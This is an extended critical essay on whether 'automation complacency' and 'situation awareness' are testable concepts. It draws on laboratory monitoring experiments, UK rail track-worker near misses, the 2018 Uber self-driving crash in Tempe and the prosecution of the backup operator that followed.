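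Investigators who set the standard after an accident can easily make a claim of complacency impossible to refute. If they decide that the operator should have checked often enough to catch the failure, then anyone who missed it checked too seldom, whatever the record of their behaviour shows. Investigators can avoid this by using a standard that existed before the accident, such as the checking interval in a written procedure or the usual rate among colleagues doing the same work.

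A broader idea of complacency also removes some of the evidence that could count against it. UXmatters describes a reviewer who accepts a security fix from an AI tool because the tool has been right 99% of the time, and who doesn't notice that the fix will slow the software down. The article describes such reviewers as fully engaged and says people can be fully attentive and still complacent. On that view, eye movements that showed careful reading would not rule out complacency. A record of the reviewer's checks still might, because the article also defines complacency as cutting back on one's own verification. If she ran every performance test her team normally runs and all of them passed, she would not be complacent by that definition.

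Many accidents leave no record of where the operator was looking. An aircraft's recorders, for example, keep voices and flight data but generally not where the pilots looked. Popper's criterion requires only that a refuting observation be possible, so a claim of complacency can still be scientific without such a record, though the investigator has no good reason to assert it. The claim becomes unfalsifiable when the investigator treats the operator's failure to notice a problem as sufficient proof of complacency, because then no record could count against it.

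### Measurement that predicts and measurement that explains

The 2008 reply depends on whether researchers can measure their constructs, which raises the question of what the numbers stand for. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science put the same question to psychologists who measured sensations. The physicist Norman Campbell, an influential member, held that measurement required something like addition. The weight of two rocks together is the sum of their separate weights, but nobody had said what it would mean to add one sensation of loudness to another. Stanley Smith Stevens, a Harvard psychologist whose loudness scale was the committee's main target, answered in 1946 with a much looser definition, under which assigning numbers to things by a consistent rule counts as measurement.

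David Hand, a British statistician, later described a continuum between these positions. At one end is representational measurement, in which relations between numbers match relations between things, as with weight. At the other is operational measurement, in which the procedure defines the quantity and people judge it by its usefulness. A quality-of-life questionnaire might help doctors predict suicide risk even if nobody can say what single quantity it records.

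Hand's continuum may offer human factors researchers a compromise. If workload, situation awareness and complacency belong near the operational end, their defenders must show that the measurements predict something, but not that the words stand for anything real in an operator's head. This is still a demanding test. A researcher could record how often operators check a system in the first hour of a shift and use the figures to predict who will miss a failure in the second hour. If the predictions are no better than guessing, the measure fails this test.

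An operational measure, however, needs a stable procedure and someone willing to improve it. Researchers who study workload have largely settled on one questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, so workload has nearly come to mean a score on it. Critics have raised problems with its scales since it was published in the 1980s, but the questionnaire has changed little and remains popular. Complacency has almost the opposite problem, because researchers infer it from detection scores, gaps between looks and ratings of trust. In Toronto these measures did not agree. If a procedure defines what it measures, these three define different things, and a prediction that succeeds with one does not support the others.

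Dekker objects that calling these constructs operational lets researchers avoid responsibility for how other people use them. Investigators list complacency and lost situation awareness as causes of accidents, and prosecutors and coroners have relied on such language too. They all mean more by these terms than a score that helps to predict other scores. In Dekker's view, researchers who publish on these constructs lend authority to that use and can't disown it by pointing to a modest definition in a laboratory report.

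His objection concerns the consequences of using the word, so it doesn't affect the experimental findings, such as the 1993 result that participants missed more failures under constant reliability. But he is right that an operational defence doesn't justify an investigator in naming complacency as a cause. An insurer can charge young drivers more because their age predicts accidents, without knowing why it does. A court deciding why one young driver left the road can't just cite his age, and needs evidence about his speed, the road surface and what he was doing at the time.

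## How far the word has been stretched beyond the experiments

A result that holds in the laboratory can fail where other people apply it. Dekker and Hollnagel's remaining criticism is that folk models "easily get overgeneralised to situations they were never meant to speak about".

*Human factors and folk models* cites a 1908 study that became a well-known case of such overgeneralisation. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson taught mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one by giving them electric shocks at the black one. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but when the boxes looked much alike, the mice learned fastest with a fairly weak shock. Textbooks later turned this into a general law that people perform best under moderate stress or arousal, often without mentioning the difficulty of the task. Yerkes and Dodson had not measured arousal,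 and their mice were learning a habit rather than exercising a skill.

The participants in the 1993 automation experiment were students with two other tasks to do, and the automation failed often. They did badly only when its reliability stayed constant.

The experiment showed that the other tasks and the constant reliability mattered, because the researchers varied both. It could not show whether students differ from professionals, or whether people respond differently when failures are rare. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh nevertheless discussed what their results meant for cockpit design in the same paper.

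These limits could have distorted the result in either direction. Someone who sees an automated routine miss malfunctions every few minutes has good reason to monitor it, so a pilot who goes years without seeing a failure might do worse than the students. But the pilot also has training and their own life at stake, so they might do better.

### A single failure

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) addressed the objection about frequent failures by letting the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group managed fuel, did the tracking task and monitored the engines at the same time. A second group had the same display but only monitored the engines. A third did a simple visual vigilance task, watching for an occasional signal.

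About half of the participants with all three tasks caught the failure. They did worse than people who watched for engine malfunctions under manual control, so the deficit does not depend on automation failing repeatedly. The single failure also makes the experiment more like accidents such as the one at Detroit, where the warning system failed the one time the crew needed it.

More participants with all three tasks caught the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes than when it happened in the last ten. People who only monitored the engines caught it equally often at either time, which fits the 1993 result for people with no other work.

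However, the group with the simple vigilance task also did worse late in the session, and they had no other work. Psychologists have known about this kind of decline since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on. If people get worse at watching a simple display for half an hour, part of the late decline in the three-task group may have the same cause. Calling the whole decline complacency would hide the possibility that some of it has nothing to do with relying on a machine.

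One failure in half an hour is also very frequent compared with real equipment. If a cockpit warning system fails once in 10,000 hours of flying, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will meet a failure about once in twelve years. The experiment's failure rate was 20,000 times higher. Researchers can easily surprise participants with a first failure in a laboratory, but they can't give them twelve years of failure-free experience beforehand.

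### Pilots and drivers

Two later studies addressed the objection about students by testing pilots. Singh and colleagues (1998) found that pilots too were poor at detecting automation failures. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) had pilots qualified to fly on instruments use a real type of cockpit alerting system in a light-aircraft simulator. The pilots caught fewer engine malfunctions with the alerting system than when they watched the engine instruments themselves.

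These studies make it hard to dismiss the 1993 result as a product of inexperienced participants or an invented machine. They support applying it to cockpits, at least for pilots who are flying and watching the engines at the same time. They don't show how large the deficit is on an ordinary flight, because pilots in a simulator know they're under observation and probably expect something to go wrong.

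Driving is further from the original task. De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) studied twenty people in a simulator of an automated highway, a proposed road on which a computer would control the cars. The participants drove normally and also let the system drive, sometimes in a platoon only a quarter of a second behind the car in front, or about seven metres at 100 km/h. In one test the system failed to react to an unexpected event, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid ending up ten centimetres behind another vehicle.

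Half of the drivers did not respond. The researchers concluded that drivers could become complacent with the automated highway, as with other automation. They also measured lower activation and less mental effort in drivers when the system was driving.

With twenty people, a result of one half is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 70%. A more serious problem is that the test did not include drivers who met the same emergency while controlling their own speed. Most such drivers would surely have braked, but the test does not show how much slower or less reliable drivers were under automation.

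The drivers also had no fuel management or tracking task competing for their attention. In the 1993 experiment, people whose only job was to monitor the automation caught nearly every failure. The driving result therefore doesn't follow from the earlier one, and seems to conflict with it if both measure the same thing. Perhaps people stay alert when they are told to watch for faults but behave like passengers when they are being driven. Some drivers may also have noticed the gap closing but wrongly assumed the system was meant to do that, especially if they had already ridden in a very close platoon.

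Other researchers published comments on the experiment. In *Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'*, de Waard and colleagues discussed the use of a simulator and whether drivers can take back control after an event the system has not detected. Researchers can study the second question without the word "complacency" by measuring how many drivers notice the event, how many understand it and how long they take to brake.

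### Complacency without automation

Accident reports apply the word to events much further from these experiments. Examples collected by Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, include a police helicopter accident in which the pilot began a demanding night flight and ignored opportunities to land as conditions got worse. Another concerns business aviation pilots who often skipped flight-control checks before take-off. After a soldier died while sports parachuting, a military inquiry criticised the organisation's "complacent approach" to safety and training.

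None of these descriptions involves someone overlooking a machine's failure. The helicopter pilot knew about the weather, and the pilots who skipped their checks left out a manual task. The parachuting inquiry describes an organisation rather than a person, so whatever it found wrong must have been in things like training, supervision and rules, not in how someone watched a gauge.

For its *Class investigation into accidents and near misses involving trains and track workers* (2017), Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) examined cases in which people worked on or near railway lines that were open to normal traffic. It listed twelve common factors and recorded which were present in each case. It found "complacency / over-familiarity" in 75% of its own earlier investigations and safety digests, more than any other factor.

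That percentage represents 21 of 28 events between October 2005 and November 2016. Aerossurance presents it as the share of track worker accidents and incidents back to 2005, which is too broad because RAIB generally investigates only after an accident or when a train driver has had to brake in an emergency. RAIB warns that its cases may not represent all the incidents that put track workers at risk. It counted 71 such incidents in 2015 alone.

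The investigators also coded ten near misses and other irregularities that they had chosen as reasonably representative of those 71. They found complacency or over-familiarity in five of the ten. Distraction of the person in charge of the group's safety was more common, at six, and so were safety plans that covered several locations or a moving worksite. Across both sets, complacency or over-familiarity appears in 26 of 38 cases (68%).

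The percentages make the investigators' count look clearer than it is. They say their list of factors is based on a subjective assessment and that other classifications are possible. They worked from the railway industry's reports on the ten cases, which they had not investigated themselves. In describing the factor, they say that the person in charge or the signaller "may have been" over-familiar with the location or over-tolerant of risk. They also judge that a more appropriate perception of risk might have prevented five of the ten incidents, but they did not measure how anyone perceived the risk at the time.

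The code also combines over-familiarity with tolerance of risk, although a person can know a stretch of track very well and be cautious, or hardly know it and take chances. Investigators recorded unfamiliarity or inexperience as a separate factor in 11 of the 28 cases (39%). Since 21 cases carry the first code, at least four must carry both. Both codes could apply to the same case because one worker may have been new to the site and another too used to it, or a newcomer may have been tolerant of risk. But the 75% total can't be used to work out how many people were over-familiar.

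*Understanding the Factors Affecting Safety Behaviours of Controllers of Site Safety*, a presentation about the people who protect track workers from trains, treats complacency and familiarity as separate factors. Its focus groups rated how often various factors contribute to incidents and near misses. Fatigue, workload and distraction were the top three, while "habitual responding (complacency)" came eighth and familiarity with the location eleventh. These ratings are opinions about frequency, whereas RAIB's figures are codes given to particular events, so the rankings could differ even if both were accurate. Together, they still show how much the importance of complacency depends on who classifies the cases and what the category includes.

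### What happened on the track

One of the ten near misses took place near Doncaster in May 2015. Three workers were walking between the rails after lunch when a train came round a curve at about 50 mph. They got clear about three seconds before it passed. The plan was for their team leader to ask the signaller to keep trains off the line, but he had not asked.

All three agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. They had walked back from the site earlier that day without the protection and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do it again. The investigation also found a more specific reason. The team leader had telephoned the signaller so many times that morning about signal tests that he did not want to bother him again. His two colleagues did not know what protection was in place and did not ask.

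The team leader left out a safety measure that he knew about. No automated system was involved, and nobody failed to detect a fault. Someone who had never relied on a machine, or who monitored machines perfectly, could still be reluctant to make another telephone call. The earlier uneventful walk may well have encouraged the second walk, but the 1993 experiment does not support this, because it did not study people deciding whether to follow a procedure.

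A case in Cardiff two weeks earlier is more like the experiment. A group was surveying track while trains were still running, with a lookout to warn them. The person in charge of safety was looking through a surveying instrument and noticed a train only just before it passed, in time to pull a colleague out of its path. The lookout had apparently given a warning, but the surveyors did not acknowledge it. The train had also come from the opposite direction to normal, on a line that had only recently begun to carry trains both ways.

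In this case, someone had to watch for a rare danger while doing other work, as participants did in the three-task condition. If the laboratory results carry over to the railway, they should help here. But RAIB's coding scheme puts such cases in a separate category, distraction of the person in charge of safety. The experiments therefore support the distraction category more than the complacency category.

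The nearest thing to automation in these cases is a radio warning system that a group of nine workers used near Hest Bank in September 2014. When a lookout with a good view of the line saw a train, he was supposed to press a switch that set off a warning where the group was working. No warning came, and the workers saw the train just in time to clear the track before it passed at 98 mph. The investigators concluded that the lookout had either pressed the wrong switch or deliberately delayed the warning and then forgotten to send it. He had been on duty without a break for almost two hours, and his vigilance had probably declined.

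The radio system had worked normally before the incident, and no warning came because the lookout did not give one. The workers depended on someone else's signal while they did their own jobs, which resembles reliance on an automated alarm. The lookout was doing a long vigilance task, the kind that gets harder with time even without automation. An investigator who calls both the workers and the lookout complacent overlooks the difference between depending on a warning and failing to give one.

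Investigators can fairly reply that they never meant to borrow from the experiments. "Complacency" was an ordinary English word before human factors researchers used it, and a team that stops taking precautions after an uneventful morning fits its ordinary meaning. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism has little force against an investigator who uses the word in that sense and describes what the team did. It applies when the scientific standing of the automation research makes the label look like an established cause.

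RAIB was cautious about the term, saying that research suggested people's behaviour may be better understood through their perception and tolerance of risk, an alternative it took from Innes-Jones. Aerossurance sees an advantage in widening the idea beyond the monitoring of automated systems, but notes that much of the research on complacency concerned such monitoring. Applying the idea more widely therefore requires evidence from those other situations. Aerossurance also raises the possibility that investigators used "complacency" as a convenient label, and points out that readers can use the published case summaries to examine the coding.

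### Reviewing the work of AI systems

Writers now apply "complacency" to people who check the output of AI systems. The UXmatters article uses it for the reviewer who accepted a tool's security fix because the tool had been right 99% of the time. The fix would slow the software down. By the article's definition, she was complacent because she cut back on her own checks, even if she read the fix attentively.

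The students in the 1993 task had to notice a brief malfunction on a gauge while doing other work by hand, whereas a reviewer has finished work in front of her and can usually decide how long to spend on it. She may read every line and still miss the slowdown, because it would appear only in a performance test. Parasuraman and Manzey's term automation bias, which covers acting on wrong advice from a machine, seems to describe her mistake at least as well as complacency does.

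An example like this cannot show that AI tools make reviewers check less. To test that, researchers could put known errors into a set of fixes and give reviewers the same fixes, described as either an AI system's work or a colleague's. They could record which tests the reviewers ran and how many errors they accepted. A questionnaire about trust would add information but could not replace either record, since people may say they trust a tool and still test its work.

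The two records also help answer different questions. If reviewers run fewer tests on fixes they believe an AI system wrote, the label has changed how much they check. If they run the same tests but accept more errors, the label must have changed how they interpret the results or what they look for. If they accept many errors under both descriptions, the errors may simply be hard to find.

Rare errors cause the same difficulty here as in the cockpit. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who checks 50 fixes will meet an average of half an error. Researchers could get more data from each person by raising the error rate, but they would then be studying a much worse tool. They could instead follow Molloy and Parasuraman's design and give each of many reviewers a long run of good fixes and a single bad one.

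Suppose such a study found that reviewers run fewer performance tests on AI-written fixes. Calling this "complacency" would add the claim that they run too few, which depends on how long the tests take and how much repair work they prevent. If a test takes ten minutes and always finds the error, and one fix in a hundred contains an error that would take five hours to repair, testing every fix saves an average of only three minutes of repair work per fix. If the repair would take fifty hours, the same test saves an average of thirty minutes. A reviewer who skips the test saves time on average in the first case and loses it in the second, though her behaviour and her trust in the tool may be exactly the same.

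## How a description of monitoring becomes a judgment of character

A reviewer who skips a ten-minute test may be using her time well or badly, and her team can work out which from how long the test and the repairs take. But people who call her complacent usually mean that she did not care enough to check. Dekker objects to this on moral as well as scientific grounds. Human factors researchers have generally defended operators by tracing their mistakes to equipment design, but he argues that they now supply words that other people use to blame operators.

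The overflowing tank shows how a description can turn into blame. The investigator sees in the alarm log that the operator did nothing for nine minutes. He compares this with how soon she should have acted. If the plant never set a limit, he may choose one that would have prevented the overflow. He then explains her delay by her attitude, concluding that she had stopped taking the alarm seriously. A manager or prosecutor can treat that attitude as negligence, because someone who takes a danger too lightly has failed in a duty. The plant dismisses her or tells its operators to be more vigilant, but leaves the faulty sensor in place.

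The log is evidence only for the nine minutes. The investigator needs other evidence for the time limit and for the attitude, and the prosecutor has to show what a reasonable operator would have done with the same alarm. This work is easy to skip in hindsight, because everyone now knows that the alarm was real. Gareth Lock, a human factors specialist whom Aerossurance cites, points out that HFACS, a widely used scheme for classifying human factors in accidents, lists complacency as an adverse mental state but does not define it. An investigator can therefore make a finding about someone's state of mind by choosing a category, without further evidence.

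Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a signal doesn't prove neglect, since even an operator who samples her displays well will miss some rare signals. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in poor system design. For example, if a warning stays on the screen for only ten seconds, the designer's choice of that duration largely determines how often a busy operator will miss it.

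Their argument doesn't apply to every miss, because some people do divide their attention badly. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* checks for this with a model that assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and identifies the one with the lowest cost. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that participants with constantly and highly reliable automation monitored in a higher-cost way. That is evidence of a poor strategy, but someone can have a poor strategy and still be trying hard.

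Even a standard that existed before the accident can mislead. In his *Field Guide* for accident investigators, Dekker points out that what looks like one person's departure from a rule may be how the whole organisation works. Suppose every operator at the plant lets a tank alarm run for two minutes and the supervisors know it. The operator on duty that night then broke the written instruction to respond at once, but she did what her colleagues do. An investigator can check this by looking at how operators respond on ordinary nights, and may find that only she waited.

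Some organisations, such as the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, don't use the word as a reproach. The Institute's bulletin article *Complacency at work* (2013) explains that the term refers to a natural human response to a very familiar situation. But it goes on to list findings that accident investigators used to make, such as poor maintenance and the lack of a dedicated lookout, and attributes many of them to complacency. Even if no insult is intended, a shipowner who sees a missing lookout as a symptom of complacency may try to change the crew's attitude instead of assigning a lookout.

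Dekker's examples of legal blame concern lost situation awareness more than complacency. In one criminal case, two people had died in an accident, and prosecutors argued that the operator's loss of situation awareness amounted to criminal negligence. In another case, an American jet bombed three British soldiers by mistake in Afghanistan in 2007. The coroner at the inquest concluded that the aircrew had lost situational awareness, because they were looking at the wrong village when they attacked. Dekker thinks that in such settings the phrase stands for a duty of care, so whatever the operator did not know becomes something she should have known.

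The criminal case supports Dekker better than the inquest does. The prosecutors, as Dekker describes them, inferred guilt directly from a state of mind. The coroner's finding included a specific fact, that the crew were looking at the wrong village, which would matter whatever term was used for their behaviour. Dekker does not report how the criminal case ended. Examples like these also cannot show that prosecutors would bring fewer charges if researchers had never introduced the term, because lawyers could accuse people of inattention long before the field of human factors existed.

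### Whether some people are more complacent than others

People who judge someone's character assume that the fault lies in the person and would appear in other jobs. Psychologists can test part of this assumption by asking whether some people are more likely than others to miss automation failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to do this, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale. According to MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, 139 undergraduates rated the 20 statements in the original version from one to five. One statement was that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers.

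Agreeing with that statement shows a person's attitude to machines but very little about how conscientious she is. The researchers meant to measure favourable attitudes to automation, which they thought might lead to "premature cognitive commitment", meaning that a person forms a fixed view early and stops questioning it. A high score is therefore poor evidence of smugness or neglect, despite the scale's name.

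Singh and colleagues (1993), in *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, compared complacency scores with behaviour. Twenty-four non-pilots did the same kind of flight simulation as in the better-known 1993 study. Among participants with high complacency scores, those who scored higher tended to detect fewer of the automation's failures (r = −0.42). Extraversion was unrelated to monitoring. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who reported feeling more energetic detected more failures at first. The researchers described the relationships they found as modest.

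A correlation of −0.42 means that the scores and the detection rates shared about 18% of their variation. The estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only some of the 24 participants. If half of them counted as high scorers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.8 and +0.2. Participants also detected fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant, as in the better-known study. That difference was very large in the better-known study, so when predicting misses, it makes sense to check whether the automation's reliability is constant before giving the operator a questionnaire.

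*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes other weaknesses in the scale. Some statements refer to outdated technology such as video recorders and library card catalogues. The original researchers sorted the statements into groups using answers from about seven people per statement, a small sample for that kind of analysis. Later researchers have often ignored the groups and combined all the answers into one score.

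Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation, many of them set in situations with a heavy workload, and tested them on 475 people recruited online. The answers formed two scales, one for attitudes to using automation to reduce workload and one for attitudes to monitoring it. The researchers then asked respondents how often they would check the automated system in imaginary situations. Only the monitoring scale was reliably related to these answers. The correlation was −0.42, the same as in the earlier study, but this is a coincidence because the two studies measured different things.

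Nobody in the 2019 study supervised a machine. People who say they value checking will probably also say they would check in an imaginary control room, so a single survey cannot show that either answer matches what they do. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that records of real monitoring, such as eye tracking, would be stronger evidence. Until such records support the scale, employers have little reason to use it to select staff, and courts have even less reason to use it to judge anyone.

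Better data would not necessarily support blaming the operator either. Even if a test did identify people who were bad at monitoring, a high score would not establish that one of them had neglected a particular display on a particular night. The employer might also be at fault for giving that person the job, since it could have used the test.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and the automated system and to take over in an emergency. A camera inside the car recorded her face, so investigators could see that she had been looking away instead of having to infer it from the crash.

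The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the automated system detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified it as a pedestrian, because the software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and so could not predict its path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to delay braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The system sounded a warning to Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

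Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active and varied how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and again about six seconds before impact, then looked up with one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

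Vasquez's lawyers later argued that the margin was smaller. Herzberg would have come into an attentive driver's normal view 3.9 seconds before impact, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, a difference of 1.8 seconds. But that subtraction understates the margin, because a car braking steadily to a halt covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. From 243 feet away at about 44 mph, a driver could have waited roughly two and a half seconds before braking hard and still stopped before reaching her. Looking at the road would probably have made a difference, though a driver might still not have recognised a person in dark clothes at night.

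### Complacency as a charge against the company

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, which it attributed to distraction by her personal phone. It listed Uber's shortcomings as contributing factors, including the lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with "operators' automation complacency". The statement of probable cause therefore mentions complacency only as a hazard that the company should have managed.

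The board had plenty of evidence that Uber had not managed automation complacency among its operators. The company at first put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars. It had installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings, and the board found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's before the crash. Apparently nobody at Uber had found fault with her character by then. The company had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

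Dekker's point about routine departures from rules applies to phone use. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, so 18 violators do not show that phone use was the norm. But managers usually checked recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the true number was probably higher, perhaps much higher. Regular checks would have shown whether Vasquez was an exception.

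The NTSB used the word against Vasquez as well as the company. In one finding, it called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement. He asked why anyone would look at a phone so often, noted that Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times, and answered, "Automation complacency!" He used the same phrase about Uber's decision to remove the second person when the tests were going well.

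Landsberg at least called both the operator and the company complacent. But the managers were not monitoring a display when they changed the staffing, so the experiments on missed failures are not evidence about their decision. He could have criticised the company without the term by saying that Uber removed a safeguard because it had not yet needed one.

The board's research summary also combines incompatible sources. It defines complacency as a decline in performance caused by inadequate monitoring, and cites Parasuraman and Manzey together with Moray and Inagaki, although Moray and Inagaki objected to calling operators complacent. In a footnote, it gives the older definition, based on self-satisfaction and an unjustified assumption. A reader could therefore take the finding about Vasquez as a description of where she looked or as a criticism of her attitude.

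Marc Green, a human factors consultant, thinks the term is more a criticism than a description. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that the board explained at length why people monitor reliable machines badly, then blamed the person Uber had put in that position. In his view, terms like automation complacency encourage this by locating the cause in the operator's mind. He suggests leaving the term out to see whether the explanation loses anything. Saying that Vasquez monitored a reliable system for dozens of uneventful trips and then watched less closely seems to explain as much without it.

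Green's charge of circularity is less convincing. The board had a recording of the operator's eyes, which would have shown the same pattern if Herzberg had crossed a minute later, so it did not need to infer her self-satisfaction from the collision, as he imagines it did. He also attributes Landsberg's exclamation to the whole board. In the statement of probable cause, which Green regards as the real injustice, the board attributed her failure to phone use rather than complacency, so it could have reached the same conclusion about her without ever having heard the term.

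He has a stronger case on causation. The recording shows that Vasquez looked away, but not that her experience with a reliable car led her to do so. Many people look at phones while driving ordinary cars. Investigators could have compared recordings from her first and last weeks as a sole operator, if Uber had kept them. If she looked down more as the uneventful trips accumulated, that would support the board's explanation. If she looked down just as much from the start, those trips were probably not the reason.

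### The prosecution

Prosecutors decided separately about the company and the operator. Phoenix New Times reports that county attorney Sheila Polk, who took over the case because another office had a conflict of interest, decided in March 2019 that Uber had committed no crime. The safety board published its criticism of the company eight months later. KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020) reports that a grand jury indicted Vasquez that year on one count of negligent homicide and that she pleaded not guilty.

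Vasquez's own lawyers wanted the grand jurors to hear about automation complacency. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury, partly because prosecutors had not told it that inattention was a predictable result of supervising automation. They also said prosecutors had compared Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car. They presented Arizona's test for negligent homicide as whether she had grossly departed from the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and argued that the right comparison was with someone else employed to monitor a fully automated car.

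This use of the research is the opposite of the one Dekker fears. If most people in that seat would have stopped watching, a person who stopped watching did not grossly depart from what most people would do. But to make that comparison properly, the lawyers would have needed to know how much other operators looked away, and Uber checked too rarely to show that. A court might also decide that a common practice was unreasonable, and then the comparison would help her less.

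Kratter and Morrison also claimed more support from the safety board than it had given. They said her conduct barely reached the board's top ten concerns, because the finding about her distraction came tenth in a numbered list. The board did not present the list as a ranking, and it named her failure to monitor as the probable cause. They were right that the probable cause finding was not a legal conclusion. Under federal regulations, the board's investigations are fact-finding proceedings that do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities.

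A judge denied the motion, according to ABC15, a Phoenix television station. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, which NHPR covered in *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Defence lawyer Albert Morrison replied that Uber should share some of the blame, and that a crash had been bound to happen eventually given the company's decision to leave her alone in the car.

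Brady's remark relied only on a duty and a failure to carry it out, not on any theory of complacency. The case therefore counts against the idea that people blame operators because of the label. It does not show that the label is harmless, because a prosecutor in another case could use the older definition to help describe complacency as indifference. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no trial jury had to decide whether the research reduced her responsibility.

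Green suggests a broader reason why the blame fell on her. People tend to see whatever happened last and nearest to an accident as its cause, and an operator is usually there at the end. He cites Holden's 2009 review of 27 accidents, in which the NTSB named a person as the cause of 26. If he is right, investigators who stopped using the word "complacency" might still name operators as the cause under some other description.

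### Explaining and excusing

Researchers who use the term can reply that they mean the effect of competing tasks, as *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* does, not a flaw of character. Merritt and colleagues note that shifting attention towards manual work may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable. A pilot who stops checking an engine gauge because she has to manage the fuel is not idle or pleased with herself. Experts show the same pattern, and it would be odd to accuse them of not taking their work seriously.

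This defends the research well but makes it harder to apply to Tempe. Vasquez had no steering or braking to do while the system was working. The tablet she used to record events required little attention, and she did not touch it in the 19 minutes before the crash. In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught nearly every failure. Whatever competed for her attention was mostly not the kind of work the experimenters gave their participants.

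The dispute over her phones therefore matters to the science as well as the law. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, which was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was reading Uber's employee messaging program on a work phone on her knee. She had told investigators that she was using the tablet, but its data contradicted this. The streaming records show that the programme was playing but not where she was looking, and the phone in the console was out of the camera's view.

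If she was reading work messages, her situation was closer to the experiments, because one part of her job was taking her attention from another and her employer had some control over both. If she was watching television, she had chosen the competing activity herself. The long uneventful drive might still help explain why she wanted something to watch, but research on dividing attention between tasks would not be the main evidence for that.

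Even a complete explanation of the Uber operator's behaviour would not settle whether she was responsible for it. A physiologist can explain why a driver who has been awake for 20 hours cannot help falling asleep, but people may still hold him responsible for setting out, because he knew he was tired and could have stayed at home. Similarly, perhaps nobody could have watched that road with full attention for a whole shift, but an operator can decide beforehand whether to have a television programme playing. Uber had also covered its rule against phones in operators' training.

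The same reasoning applies more strongly to Uber, because it had months to think about the problem. The more predictable it is that a person alone in a reliable car will stop watching, the more responsible an employer is for relying on that person to watch. Blaming Uber doesn't mean clearing Vasquez, since both may have had a fair chance to prevent the death.

Uber already threatened to dismiss people who broke its rule, and it had dismissed some. This is only weak evidence that punishment fails, because operators may have known how rarely anyone looked at the recordings. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in that seat looks away from the road for several seconds. Such a chime could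 have sounded on the crash trip during the 26.5-second look, more than 20 minutes before the car reached Herzberg.

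## The same criticism of situation awareness

Critics have made much the same complaints about situation awareness as about complacency. Human factors researchers use the term for what a person knows about her surroundings, such as what a driver knows about the road. A camera can record where the driver is looking, but not what she knows. The standard account, a 1995 model by the American engineer Mica Endsley, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At the first level, a driver sees a woman with a bicycle beside the road. At the second, the driver realises that the woman is starting to cross, and at the third, the driver expects her to be in the lane in about three seconds.

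These levels let a researcher ask whether the driver failed to see the woman or saw her and misjudged what she would do. Brighter street lights might help with the first failure but would do little for the second.

### Stopping a simulation to ask questions

Endsley's best-known way of measuring awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). An air traffic controller, for example, works in a simulator until the researcher freezes it without warning and blanks the screen. A computer then shows her questions drawn at random from a prepared list, such as how high a certain aircraft is, whether two aircraft are getting too close, and which aircraft will leave her airspace next. The researcher compares her answers with the simulator's record and restarts the session.

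The score doesn't depend on anything going wrong. A controller can score badly in a session with no failures, or score well a minute before she mishandles a failure. By contrast, the 1993 detection scores measured only how people responded to failures.

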